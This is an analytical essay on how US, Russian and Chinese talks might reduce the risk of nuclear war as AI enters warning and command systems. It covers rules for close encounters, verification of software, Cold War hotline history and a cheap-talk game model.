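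The most serious discussion would be between the United States and Russia, since Russia is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed torpedo. In return for a Russian concession on Poseidon, Washington could promise always to put a crew aboard any B-21 bomber carrying nuclear weapons. The US Air Force has designed the new B-21 so that it might one day fly without a crew, but it has not decided to use it that way. Moscow would place little value on the promise because it would give up an option that the Air Force may never need.

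### Rules for close encounters

Rules of behaviour restrict what forces do near each other without restricting their weapons. Su and colleagues recommend such rules for AI because bans on whole capabilities are unlikely, and suggest two US-Soviet agreements as models.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 was a response to years of dangerous maneuvers by American and Soviet forces. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement requires ships to keep well clear of each other and bars them from aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships. Pilots may not simulate attacks on ships. Each side gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft, and naval officers meet every year to go over what went wrong.

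The agreement has a good record. In 1985 John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, who was not an enthusiast for arms control, said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The two governments postponed that year's meeting after a Soviet sentry shot an American officer in East Germany, but they did not end the series. It helped that the navies were similar, that officers ran the meetings without publicity, and that both sides had been frightened by earlier incidents. But the rules did not stop Soviet ships from deliberately bumping two American warships in February 1988, in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

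The 1989 agreement extended the approach to all the armed forces. It covers interference with command networks, accidental entry into the other side's territory, lasers that could injure people or damage equipment, and "special caution areas", where both sides agree to take extra care. It also lists radio frequencies and phrases for commanders to use, and set up a joint military commission. There is little evidence of how well it worked, because the Soviet Union broke up less than two years after the agreement took effect.

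Much of this assumes that somebody is aboard. A captain can judge what "well clear" means, which suited the Americans in 1972 because they did not want fixed distances. A programmer has to give an uncrewed boat a specific distance, and a rival who learns it can sail right up to that limit. A captain also fears dying, which encourages caution. In March 2023 Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and one of them hit its propeller, after which the drone crashed. The pilots might have been more careful if the drone had carried a crew, though Washington might also have reacted more strongly if people had died.

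Automated defences on ships add a further risk. According to CNAS (2022), nuclear command in the United States and China still required a human decision at the time, but some ships' defences did not. A swarm of drones sent to photograph a destroyer could set off those defences before anyone worked out the drones' purpose. Kahl proposes requiring a person to approve any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, and having each side give notice of exercises with drone swarms. A captain facing real missiles would object to the first rule, so it would need an exception for self-defence, which could be broad enough to make the rule ineffective.

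The yearly meeting adapts best to uncrewed vehicles. Officers could replay the records of an uncrewed boat that came too close and find out whether a person or the software set its course. Agreed signals would also work if every uncrewed vehicle could identify itself and someone ashore had to answer the radio.

The old rules are least useful for protecting submarines. They barely cover submerged ones, because neither navy wanted to discuss where its submarines were. Su and colleagues mention an Australian, British and American trial of AI that searches sonar data for Chinese submarines. Rules about distances would not affect this kind of search. A special caution area outside a submarine base might keep tracking drones away. China would like one near Hainan, so the United States would probably refuse.

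Russia and several NATO members have their own versions of the 1972 agreement and could amend each one separately. The United States and China both accept a voluntary 2014 code for encounters at sea. India and Pakistan have a simpler rule, agreed in 1991, that their combat aircraft stay at least ten kilometres from each other's airspace. The agreement lists fighters, bombers, reconnaissance aircraft, jet trainers and armed helicopters, but not drones, which both countries used in large numbers in May 2025. To add drones, the two countries would need to meet and agree on one line of text.

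## Obstacles to restarting the talks

India and Pakistan have not announced a meeting to add drones to their 1991 agreement. Governments have several reasons for turning down useful talks that would take little effort, and each reason needs a different remedy. They may want to put pressure on a rival, doubt that they could check its answers, or fear what their own answers would reveal. They may also no longer employ the people who could conduct the talks.

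### Linkage

Talks that make an accident less likely help both sides, so a government that refuses them also harms itself. It may still come out ahead if the rival wants the talks more. As pure leverage, withholding talks pays if

*p* × *C* > *B*

where *C* is the value of the concession the government hopes for, *p* is the chance that withholding produces it, and *B* is the benefit it gives up in the meantime. Governments probably set *B* too low, because nobody notices an accident that talks have prevented.

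Russia would gain a great deal if refusing talks won concessions from Washington. According to NTI's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026), Moscow has made further progress on nuclear risk depend on a change in American support for Ukraine. In September Ryabkov also complained that Washington was discussing secondary matters while pushing Russia out of energy markets, Govorit Moskva reported. But an American president is very unlikely to change policy on a war or an export market in return for talks about warning software, so Russia's refusal makes little sense as leverage. It makes more sense as a way to avoid rewarding a rival, which is also why Washington broke off the dialogue in 2022.

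In 1969, Richard Nixon tried to make the start of missile talks depend on Soviet help over Vietnam and the Middle East, an approach known as linkage. The Soviet Union did little to help, and the talks opened that November anyway.

In May 1972 the Soviet Union had a strong excuse to avoid talks with the United States. It was arming North Vietnam, American bombs had damaged Soviet merchant ships in Haiphong, and Nixon had just ordered the harbour mined. Some Soviet leaders wanted to cancel his visit to Moscow, but Leonid Brezhnev received him two weeks after the mining. During the visit the two leaders signed the SALT agreements, and their naval chiefs signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

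The Afghan war is a closer parallel to Ukraine, because Soviet troops were doing the fighting. From 1986 the United States supplied their opponents with missiles that shot down Soviet aircraft. The two governments still agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in September 1987 and signed a treaty banning a class of missiles that December. However, Mikhail Gorbachev was already looking for a way out of Afghanistan. Putin has shown no such wish in Ukraine, so the fact that talks survived one proxy war doesn't mean they would survive this one.

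AI could become one more issue in wider security negotiations. In May 2024 the State Department invited Russia and China to promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Alex Brideau of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, thought Moscow might want to add the subject to the wider security issues it hoped to negotiate, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. His colleague Jeremy Chan expected Beijing to hesitate because Washington would neither rule out using nuclear weapons first nor reduce its stockpile.

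China accepted the Lima sentence six months later without getting either, and Russia published its own promise in 2026, apparently without getting anything in return. Brideau's forecast has been more accurate about talks than about the pledge. At the United Nations in 2025, Russia wanted nuclear-armed states to discuss AI together with other strategic stability issues.

Instead of linking nuclear risk to other disputes, governments can keep it separate, which they find easiest to do quietly. China suspended its nuclear consultation with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. But in 2026 Chinese and American officials met on the margins of multilateral gatherings to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). An informal meeting doesn't look like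 a reward, and a government gains little by suspending it in protest. An accusation is a bad way to begin a conversation about false alarms, though the same officials could presumably hold one.

A government that can count on strategic talks however it behaves has one less reason to behave well, as Poland and the Baltic states argue about Russia. But Russia has now fought in Ukraine for nearly five years without a strategic dialogue, and there is little sign that losing the dialogue has restrained it.

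### Verification

Software is harder to verify than a missile silo because satellites cannot photograph it and the owner of a program in a classified network can replace it overnight, whereas a silo takes months or years to build. Inspectors who confirmed that a computer held a certain program in the morning would not know whether it still did that night, and they might not understand how the program worked. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026), a paper for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, reports a concern among Chinese analysts that neither side can accurately judge the basis of the other's AI decisions.

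Engineers have made progress on the narrower problem of proving something about an object without showing it. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston (2014) proposed inspecting a warhead by firing neutrons through it at detectors that its owner had preloaded with a kind of negative image of a genuine warhead. If the inspected warhead matches, the two patterns add up to a blank, and the inspector learns that it is genuine but nothing about its design.

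The equivalent for software starts with a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the code completely, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. A state could give its rival the hash of its approved warning program. It could then run the program through agreed tests inside a secure part of a processor, which would sign a record of what ran and how it scored. In *Attestable Audits*, Christoph Schnabl and colleagues (2025) built a prototype along these lines for language models, designed for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other.

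For nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), this method could show that a program with certain test scores exists, but not that the same program is connected to the radars. The signature is also only as trustworthy as the processor that produces it, and the state under inspection owns that processor. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to such a machine could extract its signing keys using equipment worth less than $1,000. American companies design most of these processors, so China would be very unlikely to install one in a missile bunker to reassure Washington.

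Other researchers want to monitor the hardware. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) identified six largely independent ways to check on large AI projects, including security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. They warned that much of this technology does not exist yet. Their methods are for projects that use thousands of advanced chips, which are somewhat like missile silos in being hard to hide, because they need large buildings and a great deal of electricity. The methods may not work for a program that sorts radar tracks, which might run on one server.

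Human control depends on what people do, so better engineering would not make it fully verifiable. A signed test score does not show whether the officer on duty looks at the original data or just clicks "confirm".

Governments have exchanged promises about nuclear software before without being able to check them. In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other's countries, and Clinton and Jiang Zemin made a similar promise in June 1998. The promises were mostly symbolic, as critics said, because crews could reload the old targets within minutes. But they did mean that an American missile launched by accident would have headed for the ocean.

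Unverified promises are much riskier when a state can gain by secretly breaking them. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which has no inspections, and went on to build an enormous secret weapons programme. A promise not to use AI to find submarines carries a similar risk, because a state that broke it could win a large military advantage. A promise that people will decide on nuclear use is less risky, since few leaders would gain by secretly letting a machine decide for them.

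Rivals could therefore begin with promises that each would want to keep anyway, and leave other promises until inspection improves. Verification is a serious obstacle to a treaty on AI in NC3, but it is not a good reason to refuse to meet, because governments can start talking without inspectors and settle verification at the end of the negotiation.

### Secrecy and unequal positions

An honest answer about AI in a state's warning system can reveal a weakness, even if the answer is that the system uses none. A state with no such AI may prefer its rival to imagine a fast and formidable system. A state that has learned to track its rival's submarines will hide this so that the rival's navy doesn't change its habits. If it has tried and failed, it may hide that too, because the rival will spend money guarding against a threat that doesn't exist.

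Soviet secrecy was at least as strict when the SALT talks began in 1969. John Newhouse recounts in *Cold Dawn* (1973) that a Soviet general, Nikolai Ogarkov, took an American delegate aside and asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of his delegation's civilians, who were not supposed to know about them. The talks still worked because the Americans supplied figures for both sides from their own intelligence, and the Soviet delegates could bargain over those figures without having to volunteer any.

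Ogarkov's solution depended on satellites that could count silos. For AI, the nearest substitute is published material. Saalman found that the United States discloses far more official policy on AI and nuclear weapons than China does, and that India discloses even less. Technical papers, press reports and industry announcements cover the three countries more evenly, so she sees them as a better basis for confidence-building measures than official policy. An American officer could bring a Chinese journal article on tracking glide vehicles to a meeting and ask what its findings imply about false alarms, without asking whether the Chinese military uses the method.

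Published sources don't fully show how militaries use AI, because researchers publish what they can build but militaries don't say what they have installed. These sources can also disappear. Saalman notes that references to the lessons of nuclear disarmament in material from India-led AI summits are vanishing from the internet.

The unequal strength of the United States and China is another obstacle. Chinese analysts already fear that American AI could find their nuclear forces, and Yuan reports that they also expect it to improve missile defences against any weapons that survived a strike. Pranay Vaddi, the former White House arms control official, gave them some reason to worry in his ChinaTalk interview. He suggested that conventional weapons already circling in the area might one day destroy a mobile launcher hidden in a forest, so the United States would not need to reserve two or three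 nuclear weapons for it. Vaddi offered this as a possible route to smaller arsenals, but a Chinese planner would notice that it would also make a disarming strike possible without nuclear weapons.

The weaker side therefore has more to fear, but it may also have more reason to wait, because if it is catching up, it will bargain from a better position in five years. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, and Yuan judges that it still trails in military AI but is closing the gap rapidly. Chatham House argues that waiting for equal numbers of warheads is futile. The United States aims to be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, so a larger Chinese arsenal would give it more targets and a reason to build more weapons itself. This argument is strong, but it is less persuasive to Beijing because Washington is using the Chinese build-up to justify its own.

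Russia, by contrast, has the largest arsenal but much weaker AI than either of the others. It would gain most from trading restraint in one field for restraint in the other, which is another reason to expect it to insist on a combined agenda.

These incentives apply mainly to talks that might lock in each side's position. Explaining how officers handle a software failure would not stop China from building warheads or the United States from improving its models. Leaving the use of AI to find submarines and launchers off the first agenda would remove much of the reason to delay, but that is the use that worries China most.

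### Three-way talks

The three-way limits on weapons that Washington wants run into a problem of arithmetic. Let *A*, *R* and *C* be the numbers of American, Russian and Chinese warheads. Russia wants at least as many as the United States:

*R* ≥ *A*

Some Americans want enough to match Russia and China together, because the two might act at the same time:

*A* ≥ *R* + *C*

Both conditions can be met only if China gives up all its nuclear weapons. Chatham House found American experts divided over the second condition. Some want more warheads to counter both rivals, while others think the current number is enough because deterring two rivals does not require matching their combined total. American negotiators cannot know what to ask for until Washington settles this question.

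Russia, China and the United States also have different enemies. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired general who once ran the Russian defence ministry's treaty department, told Averre for *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (2026) that Russia deters the United States, Britain and France, while China deters the United States and India. He thought that if China joins the talks, Britain, France, India and Pakistan should too. But he also asked, partly joking, whether Britain, with its "three-and-a-half nuclear submarines", would then get to inspect the entire Russian arsenal. If every state that Moscow wants in the talks makes inspections less acceptable to Moscow, demanding their inclusion has the same effect as refusing to negotiate.

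Great powers have accepted unequal limits before. In 1922 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to hold battleships in a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan took the smaller share partly because the other two promised not to strengthen most of their Pacific bases. The bargain lasted until Japan demanded equality and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave.

China might set a similar condition. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, expects Moscow and Beijing to bring up Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system. Trump told Fox News on the morning of the Shenzhen summit that when he asks the Chinese to stop building weapons, they ask whether he will cut 2,000 American ones. Such a cut would still leave the United States with nearly three times the Chinese total. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi's published remarks that day omitted China's usual demand that the United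 States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any talks. The omission may be an opening, but it occurred in only one speech.

Even talks that set no limits are more fragile with three participants. If each pair of countries has a 20% chance in any year of a quarrel bad enough to stop talks, two-way talks have an 80% chance of surviving the year. If a quarrel between any two of the three countries would stop three-way talks, and quarrels are independent, three-way talks have a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, chance of surviving. These figures are invented, but quarrels over Ukraine and Taiwan have each stopped one set of talks.

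Gottemoeller suggests a loose framework in which the American, Russian and Chinese leaders would commit to disarmament talks without ceilings or timetables. NTI wants separate American dialogues with Russia and with China, each covering AI. The two ideas are compatible, since a three-way text could give the leaders a public ceremony and authorize their officials to meet bilaterally. The Shenzhen declaration could serve as that text, though it promises talks on nuclear risks and proliferation. Ryabkov has also played down the prospect of a formal arms control dialogue in either format.

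### Talks without a treaty

New START's inspections, data deadlines and commission gave officials reasons to meet even when they did not want to. Its expiry date also forced governments to consider what should follow, although they let the treaty lapse in 2026. The dialogue promised in Shenzhen has no start date or deadline.

People with practical experience of arms control are becoming scarce. Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020, so Americans and Russians who joined the work after that have never carried one out. A negotiator who was 35 when the two countries signed the treaty is now about 51. The United States had a separate Arms Control and Disarmament Agency until 1999, when the State Department absorbed it. In July 2025 the department laid off more than 1,300 people in a reorganisation that also merged its arms control and non-proliferation bureaus. It is unclear how many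 of them worked on nuclear weapons.

Chatham House points out that much of the knowledge survives outside government, and wants unofficial talks to pass it on to younger specialists. Vaddi and Chris McGuire, who helped to produce the American and Chinese promises on human control, have both left government. Vaddi now works at Sandia, a national nuclear weapons laboratory, and at MIT. Although both men can still teach what they know, they can no longer contact Chinese counterparts on the government's behalf.

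Losing the treaty arguably also frees officials to discuss AI. A treaty commission spends its time on the weapons the treaty defines and on complaints about compliance. A dispute over the agenda prevented the meeting planned for Cairo in 2022. Talks without a treaty could begin with warning software, and American negotiators would not need a text that two-thirds of the Senate could accept. Such talks might also suit the many strategists in both countries who, according to Chatham House, see arms control more as a restraint than as a source of clarity.

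Some evidence supports this view. The United States and China have never had a nuclear arms treaty, yet they produced the Lima sentence and an incident channel for AI. The United States and Russia produced neither while New START was in force. Similarly, in November 1986 the United States deliberately exceeded the limits of SALT II, which it had signed but never ratified, and the first SALT limits on missiles had already expired. Within 18 months, Washington and Moscow had agreed on the risk reduction centres, the ban on medium-range missiles and the notices of missile launches.

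But their delegations were already negotiating in Geneva throughout that period, and their officials knew each other. No such talks are running now. The end of New START ten months ago has not led Washington and Moscow to begin a dialogue on AI. Kimball is sceptical of dialogue without a goal, noting in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the five recognised nuclear powers have had a formal process for more than 15 years without tangible results on arms control. He wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces, and Washington and Moscow to return to sustained talks on a successor to New START. A freeze would restore some of the treaty's routine, but only if the countries agreed on how to count their forces.

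Most of the experts Chatham House consulted thought that a crisis would probably have to happen before talks could restart. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A government that wants to move as fast after the next crisis will need to have kept some people who understand warning systems and know how to negotiate about them.

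## Whether dialogue lowers the risk of nuclear war

Governments have little reason to keep employing staff for strategic dialogue unless talks lower the risk of nuclear war. The argument that they do rests on four claims: AI adds to the risk that a state will use nuclear weapons by mistake, part of that risk comes from misreading the rival, talks reduce misreading, and they do so without weakening deterrence. The evidence that talks reduce misreading is weaker than most supporters admit, and the fiercest dispute is over whether talks weaken deterrence.

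### Does AI add to the risk?

No public study has measured how AI changes the error rate of a real nuclear warning system, so the argument rests mainly on how people behave under pressure. The Texas National Security Review (2025) summarises political psychologist Rose McDermott's view that common biases can undermine deterrence, especially when time is short and technologies such as AI are involved. She draws on Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, analytic thinking. A program that gives a confident answer in seconds encourages the fast kind. Kimball worries that commanders will receive a list of options drawn up by an algorithm and neglect any others. In October 1962 most of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured air strikes on Cuba, and they needed several days to settle on a blockade instead.

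Ford, who puts deterrence first, shares some of this concern. He expects leaders to refuse to let a computer make a launch decision, but fears that they could slide from using AI as support to depending on it. Matthew Kroenig of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggests in *Strategic stability in the third nuclear age* (2024) that both optimists and pessimists may overstate the importance of new technology. But he is discussing whether AI, cyberattacks and hypersonic missiles could disarm a rival, not whether software could mislead a tired officer.

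AI may prevent mistakes as well as cause them, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The case for talks holds either way. Even if AI halved the number of false alarms, the remaining ones might look unfamiliar, and each state would still benefit from knowing how its rival handles them.

### How much of the risk comes from misreading?

Dialogue with a rival cannot prevent technical faults like the one in June 1980, when a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show Soviet missiles that did not exist. But officers' beliefs about the rival affect how they respond to such an alarm. By Bayes' theorem, the same alarm can mean a probable glitch in calm times and a probable attack in a crisis. Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) write in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* that the opening moves of a crisis may be the most volatile, because neither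 side yet knows how the other will interpret its actions.

Nuclear war could also start without any misunderstanding. Kroenig thinks the most likely path is escalation from a conventional war, and a leader who is losing one might use a nuclear weapon even if he understands his enemy perfectly. *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, by Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues, starts from the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of why states fight when a settlement would leave both of them better off. In his account, states hide or exaggerate their strength, cannot trust each other to keep a bargain, and bundle disputes together until no compromise can resolve them. Talks about warning systems can reduce some of the hiding and exaggerating, but they will not settle who governs Taiwan or Kashmir.

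### When cheap talk is worth listening to

An attacker can offer the same reassurances as a peaceful rival without giving anything up. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry information, and can carry more when the two sides' interests are closer.

Suppose two rivals, Northland and Southland, have each detected something odd. Each must either keep its nuclear forces at normal readiness or raise their alert level. In each cell of the table, the first number shows how good the outcome is for Northland, and the second how good it is for Southland.

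| | Southland holds | Southland raises alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Northland holds** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **Northland raises alert** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states do best if both hold. But a state that holds while its rival raises the alert gets 0, so fear alone can lead both to raise it and end up with 1 each. If *q* is the chance that Northland will hold, Southland does better by holding when

4*q* > 2*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*)

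which is true when *q* is more than one third. Suppose that Southland starts with an estimate of 25%, so it is about to raise its alert. Northland then calls to say that it is holding. If the call lifts the estimate to 50%, Southland will hold too. Northland has a reason to keep its word, because if Southland believes it, Northland gets 4 by holding and only 2 by raising its alert.

Now suppose Northland could use the moment to destroy Southland's missiles, so that raising its alert while Southland holds is worth 5 to Northland instead of 2. Even with every other number unchanged, Northland now does better by raising its alert whatever Southland does. It will still call to say it is holding, so Southland should ignore the call.

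The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that cheap talk may not reveal what the sender plans to do. Even if Northland were too frightened to hold, it would want Southland to hold, since it would then get 2 instead of 1. It would therefore send the same reassuring message as if it planned to hold. Southland would learn more from a technical detail that it could check, or from Northland's record of honest notices.

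The value of a call also depends on how well Southland's forces could survive an attack. If an attack could destroy them, Southland might rate being caught at normal readiness at −20 instead of 0. It would then need to be about 91% sure that Northland was holding before holding too, and a call that raised its estimate to only 50% would not change its decision.

### The hotline in 1967 and 1973

The Moscow-Washington hotline carried its first substantive message at 7.59 a.m. Washington time on 5 June 1967, the first day of the Six-Day War, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The archive's notes on the reply, *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, show that Johnson approved it at 8.47, the Americans sent it at 8.57 and the Soviet terminal received it at 8.59. People took 58 minutes to handle the message and send a reply, about twice the flight time of a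 missile from Russia, and the link took two minutes to deliver it.

US President Lyndon Johnson and Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin exchanged 20 hotline messages during the 1967 Six-Day War, according to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020). The best evidence that the hotline helped is Johnson's message about the aircraft he had sent to assist the USS *Liberty*. But on 10 June, Kosygin used it to threaten military action unless the fighting stopped within hours, and Johnson responded by sending the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. The crisis eased partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights.

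Johnson and Kosygin both praised the hotline. In *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War*, Simon and Simon examined whether it deserved that praise. They found that Moscow had started most of the exchanges. Miller, citing their work, adds that the hotline's speed led leaders to overlook a key meeting between diplomats, whose report was still on its way through a slower channel.

In later crises, governments also used the hotline to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger wrote that he used it during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. *Was There Really a Red Telephone Hotline During the Cold War?*, an article on History.com, finds no evidence that the hotline ever averted a nuclear disaster, though such evidence would be hard to find even if it had.

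Richard Nixon used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, but that crisis does not clearly support the case for private communication. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, recount how Israel broke a ceasefire that Kissinger had just arranged in Moscow, and Leonid Brezhnev warned that Soviet forces might impose it alone. Late on 24 October, Washington put its forces worldwide on a higher alert. Soviet leaders were puzzled, and many thought Nixon wanted to distract Americans from Watergate. Katagiri and Min conclude that both sides misread public signals and that private messages ended the standoff. However, the threat that alarmed Washington came in a private letter from Brezhnev to Nixon, and the crisis passed largely because Brezhnev opposed a military response to the alert.

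### Messages that did not get through

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had notified the Russian government weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice on to the radar crews. The rocket looked to them like a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached Boris Yeltsin, and aides activated his nuclear briefcase before it became clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Specialists still disagree about how dangerous the incident was. Relations with the United States were fairly good, and Yeltsin had little reason to expect an attack.

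The Norwegian notice was honest and early, so better relations between the two foreign ministries would not have fixed the problem, though a rehearsal might have. If governments agree to exchange notices about AI failures, they should require the officer watching the screen to acknowledge each one, and test this regularly.

In several US-Chinese crises, the Americans called and senior Chinese officials did not answer. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in May 1999, Jiang Zemin did not speak to Bill Clinton by telephone for a week. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, and American diplomats tried for hours to reach anyone senior. Senior Chinese officials also did not answer when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. None of these crises led to war, and nobody can know whether an earlier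 conversation would have calmed them. They do show that Chinese leaders treat answering a call as a political decision, which better communications equipment will not change.

India apparently did not call Pakistan after accidentally launching a missile in 2022. Officers who already know each other may find such a call easier to make, and the best precedent for this is the yearly naval meetings under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement.

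### What researchers have measured

Katagiri and Min provide the most careful test of whether leaders pay attention to what their rivals say. They collected more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, covering private Soviet and East German statements, public ones, and White House assessments. They classified a sample by hand and used it to train a statistical model to find the other passages suggesting that Moscow was willing to use force. They then compared the three sets week by week.

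Actions had the largest effect on White House opinion. A private threat from a senior official had roughly half the effect of an action, while public statements had no clear effect. This is encouraging for confidential talks, since it suggests officials take private words seriously. But the researchers measured threats, not reassurance, and a government may find it easier to believe that a rival is dangerous than that it is harmless. The comparison also assumes that when statements and White House worries rose in the same week, the two were connected.

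Bernauer and colleagues recorded 303 confidence-building treaties and organisations, covering 125 pairs of rivals from 1945 to 2006, and rated each measure from 1 to 5. A single exchange of information scores 1, and shared defence policy scores 5. The 1972 naval agreement scores 3 for its regular exchanges. The scale is based on the idea that a promise is more believable the more a state gives up to make it.

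These ratings show how well each measure should work in theory, not whether fewer crises followed. They can also be wrong. India and Pakistan's 1992 declaration against chemical weapons gets a 2, yet in 1997 India admitted to having a stockpile. Linking the ratings to peace is also difficult because rivals often sign agreements when relations are already improving, so an agreement may have contributed little to the calm that follows it.

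Other research is also mixed. Nair and Basu (2021), in *Confidence-Building Measures and Norm Diffusion in South Asia*, found that results depended on timing, subject and outside politics. *Is security still the chiefest enemy?* (2024), a history of the European measures, notes that military exercises remained a source of conflict even though governments had designed the measures largely to deal with such exercises.

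Lonergan would judge the US-Chinese talks on AI by the same modest standard as these Cold War measures, whether they make each side less opaque and accidental escalation less likely. She thinks both governments face a trade-off, because they fear AI's risks but also want its military advantages. That places them somewhere between the two versions of the game. She expects the Cold War to offer some guidance, though today's politics and the nature of AI bring new difficulties and opportunities.

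Inspectors cannot check a notice about warning software against the software itself, as they could check notices of military exercises under the Stockholm agreement of 1986. But commercial AI fails often, so Washington and Beijing could exchange dozens of notices about minor failures, and each could learn how honest the other was before anything nuclear was at stake.

### The deterrence-first case

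As an invented example, suppose that deliberate use accounts for 60% of the risk of nuclear war, misreading for 30% and purely internal faults for 10%. Talks that cut the risk from misreading by a fifth would lower the total risk by 6%, but if they also made deliberate use a tenth more likely, the total would not change. So even if supporters of dialogue are right about everything else, they have to answer the worry that it could weaken deterrence.

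Kroenig argues that the United States kept the Cold War stable mostly by having nuclear forces strong enough to deter Soviet aggression, and that strong assurances to Moscow became important later, when great-power rivalry had faded. He expects the coming period to resemble the Cold War, with China as a second major nuclear rival, so he thinks stability will depend less on dialogue and more on strength. He wants more than the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed, along with new shorter-range nuclear weapons in Europe. *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration* (Kroenig and Rosenstein, 2025) calls for immediate decisions on expanding the force.

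Ford supports approaching Russia and China now, but doubts that they will agree to anything meaningful until the United States has made real progress in rebuilding its forces. He lists nine tasks for this rebuilding, including moving stored warheads onto missiles and regaining the ability to destroy deeply buried targets. He also warns against taking the statement that a nuclear war "must never be fought" too literally, because nuclear weapons would deter nobody if adversaries believed that the United States would never use them.

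Peters, of the Heritage Foundation, focuses more on AI than on talks. He would let a commander ask an AI model how China would react to conventional attacks, which nuclear strike would be most likely to end a war, and which would be most likely to provoke an all-out response. The model would need profiles of Chinese leaders and estimates of their aims and of how much they think is at stake. Regular meetings with Chinese officers could improve those estimates, though the officers might exaggerate China's resolve if they knew their words would be used in the model.

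### The replies

The United States Institute of Peace study group recommends seeking nuclear transparency with Russia and strategic dialogue with China, but keeping expectations low. Its members think that earlier governments put dialogue ahead of defence, and that Russia and China may have mistaken American restraint for weakness. They therefore recommend continuing to invest in weapons for deterrence while pursuing dialogue. Ford was a member of the group and joined its unanimous report.

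Kimball goes further in his reply. He regards nuclear deterrence itself as "uncertain and unsustainable", and thinks no progress on reducing risks is possible without serious, sustained dialogue. He also wants states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to declare that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. The deterrence-first writers disagree with him here. Ford argues that a closely related promise, never to use nuclear weapons first, would leave American allies less protected if anyone believed it.

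| Question | Kroenig | Ford | United States Institute of Peace group | Kimball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should Washington talk now? | Yes, including hotlines and launch notices | Yes, but expect little yet | Yes, with low expectations | Yes, urgently |
| Should it prepare to deploy more warheads? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it should seek a freeze and then cuts |
| Do Moscow and Beijing want stability? | They want to change the existing order | Russia does not, and to some extent neither does China | Apparently not | Enough to make talks possible |

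None of them opposes talking, and none argues that a hotline weakens deterrence. The remaining fear is that governments will put off military spending while they wait for talks to succeed. That could happen, but talks can also lead to more spending. To win Senate votes for New START in 2010, the Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. A meeting about false alarms would give Congress even less reason than that treaty did to delay a missile.

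### Where they really disagree

The disagreement is partly about whether an arms build-up makes rivals negotiate. Kroenig and Ford both cite Ronald Reagan's as evidence that it does. After the United States sent new missiles to Europe in November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on such weapons, but four years later Moscow signed a treaty banning them. Mikhail Gorbachev's arrival in 1985 may have mattered more. Even if the build-up led to the treaty, fear was high in its early years, and in September 1983 Stanislav Petrov had to judge whether an alarm was false. The next false alarm may also come before a new build-up has had time to work. Beijing agreed to the Lima sentence on human control in 2024 without such a build-up, although it gave up little by doing so.

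They also disagree about what kind of strength keeps the peace. Beardsley and colleagues examined the challenge, the response and the challenger's reply in 300 crises from 1963 to 2019. States were best placed to avoid unwanted escalation when they acted without violence and could also show strength and resolve. This partly supports the study group's pairing of deterrence and dialogue, but the research compared violent and non-violent actions and did not compare crises with and without talks. It also found that restraint worked best when the stakes were low, and in a nuclear crisis they would be high.

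Dialogue becomes more useful when a state protects its own nuclear forces from attack. In the game, Southland could act on a reassuring call when its missiles were likely to survive, but not when an attack could destroy them. Building weapons that threaten a rival's forces therefore makes dialogue less useful to the rival. Kroenig wants American weapons to be able to hit enemy nuclear forces, because he thinks Russian and Chinese leaders value those forces more than their citizens' lives. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling, observes that the United States pursued both nuclear stability and coercion, although the two often conflicted. A Chinese officer who hears an American explain how to avoid false alarms will also wonder whether the United States could destroy his missiles.

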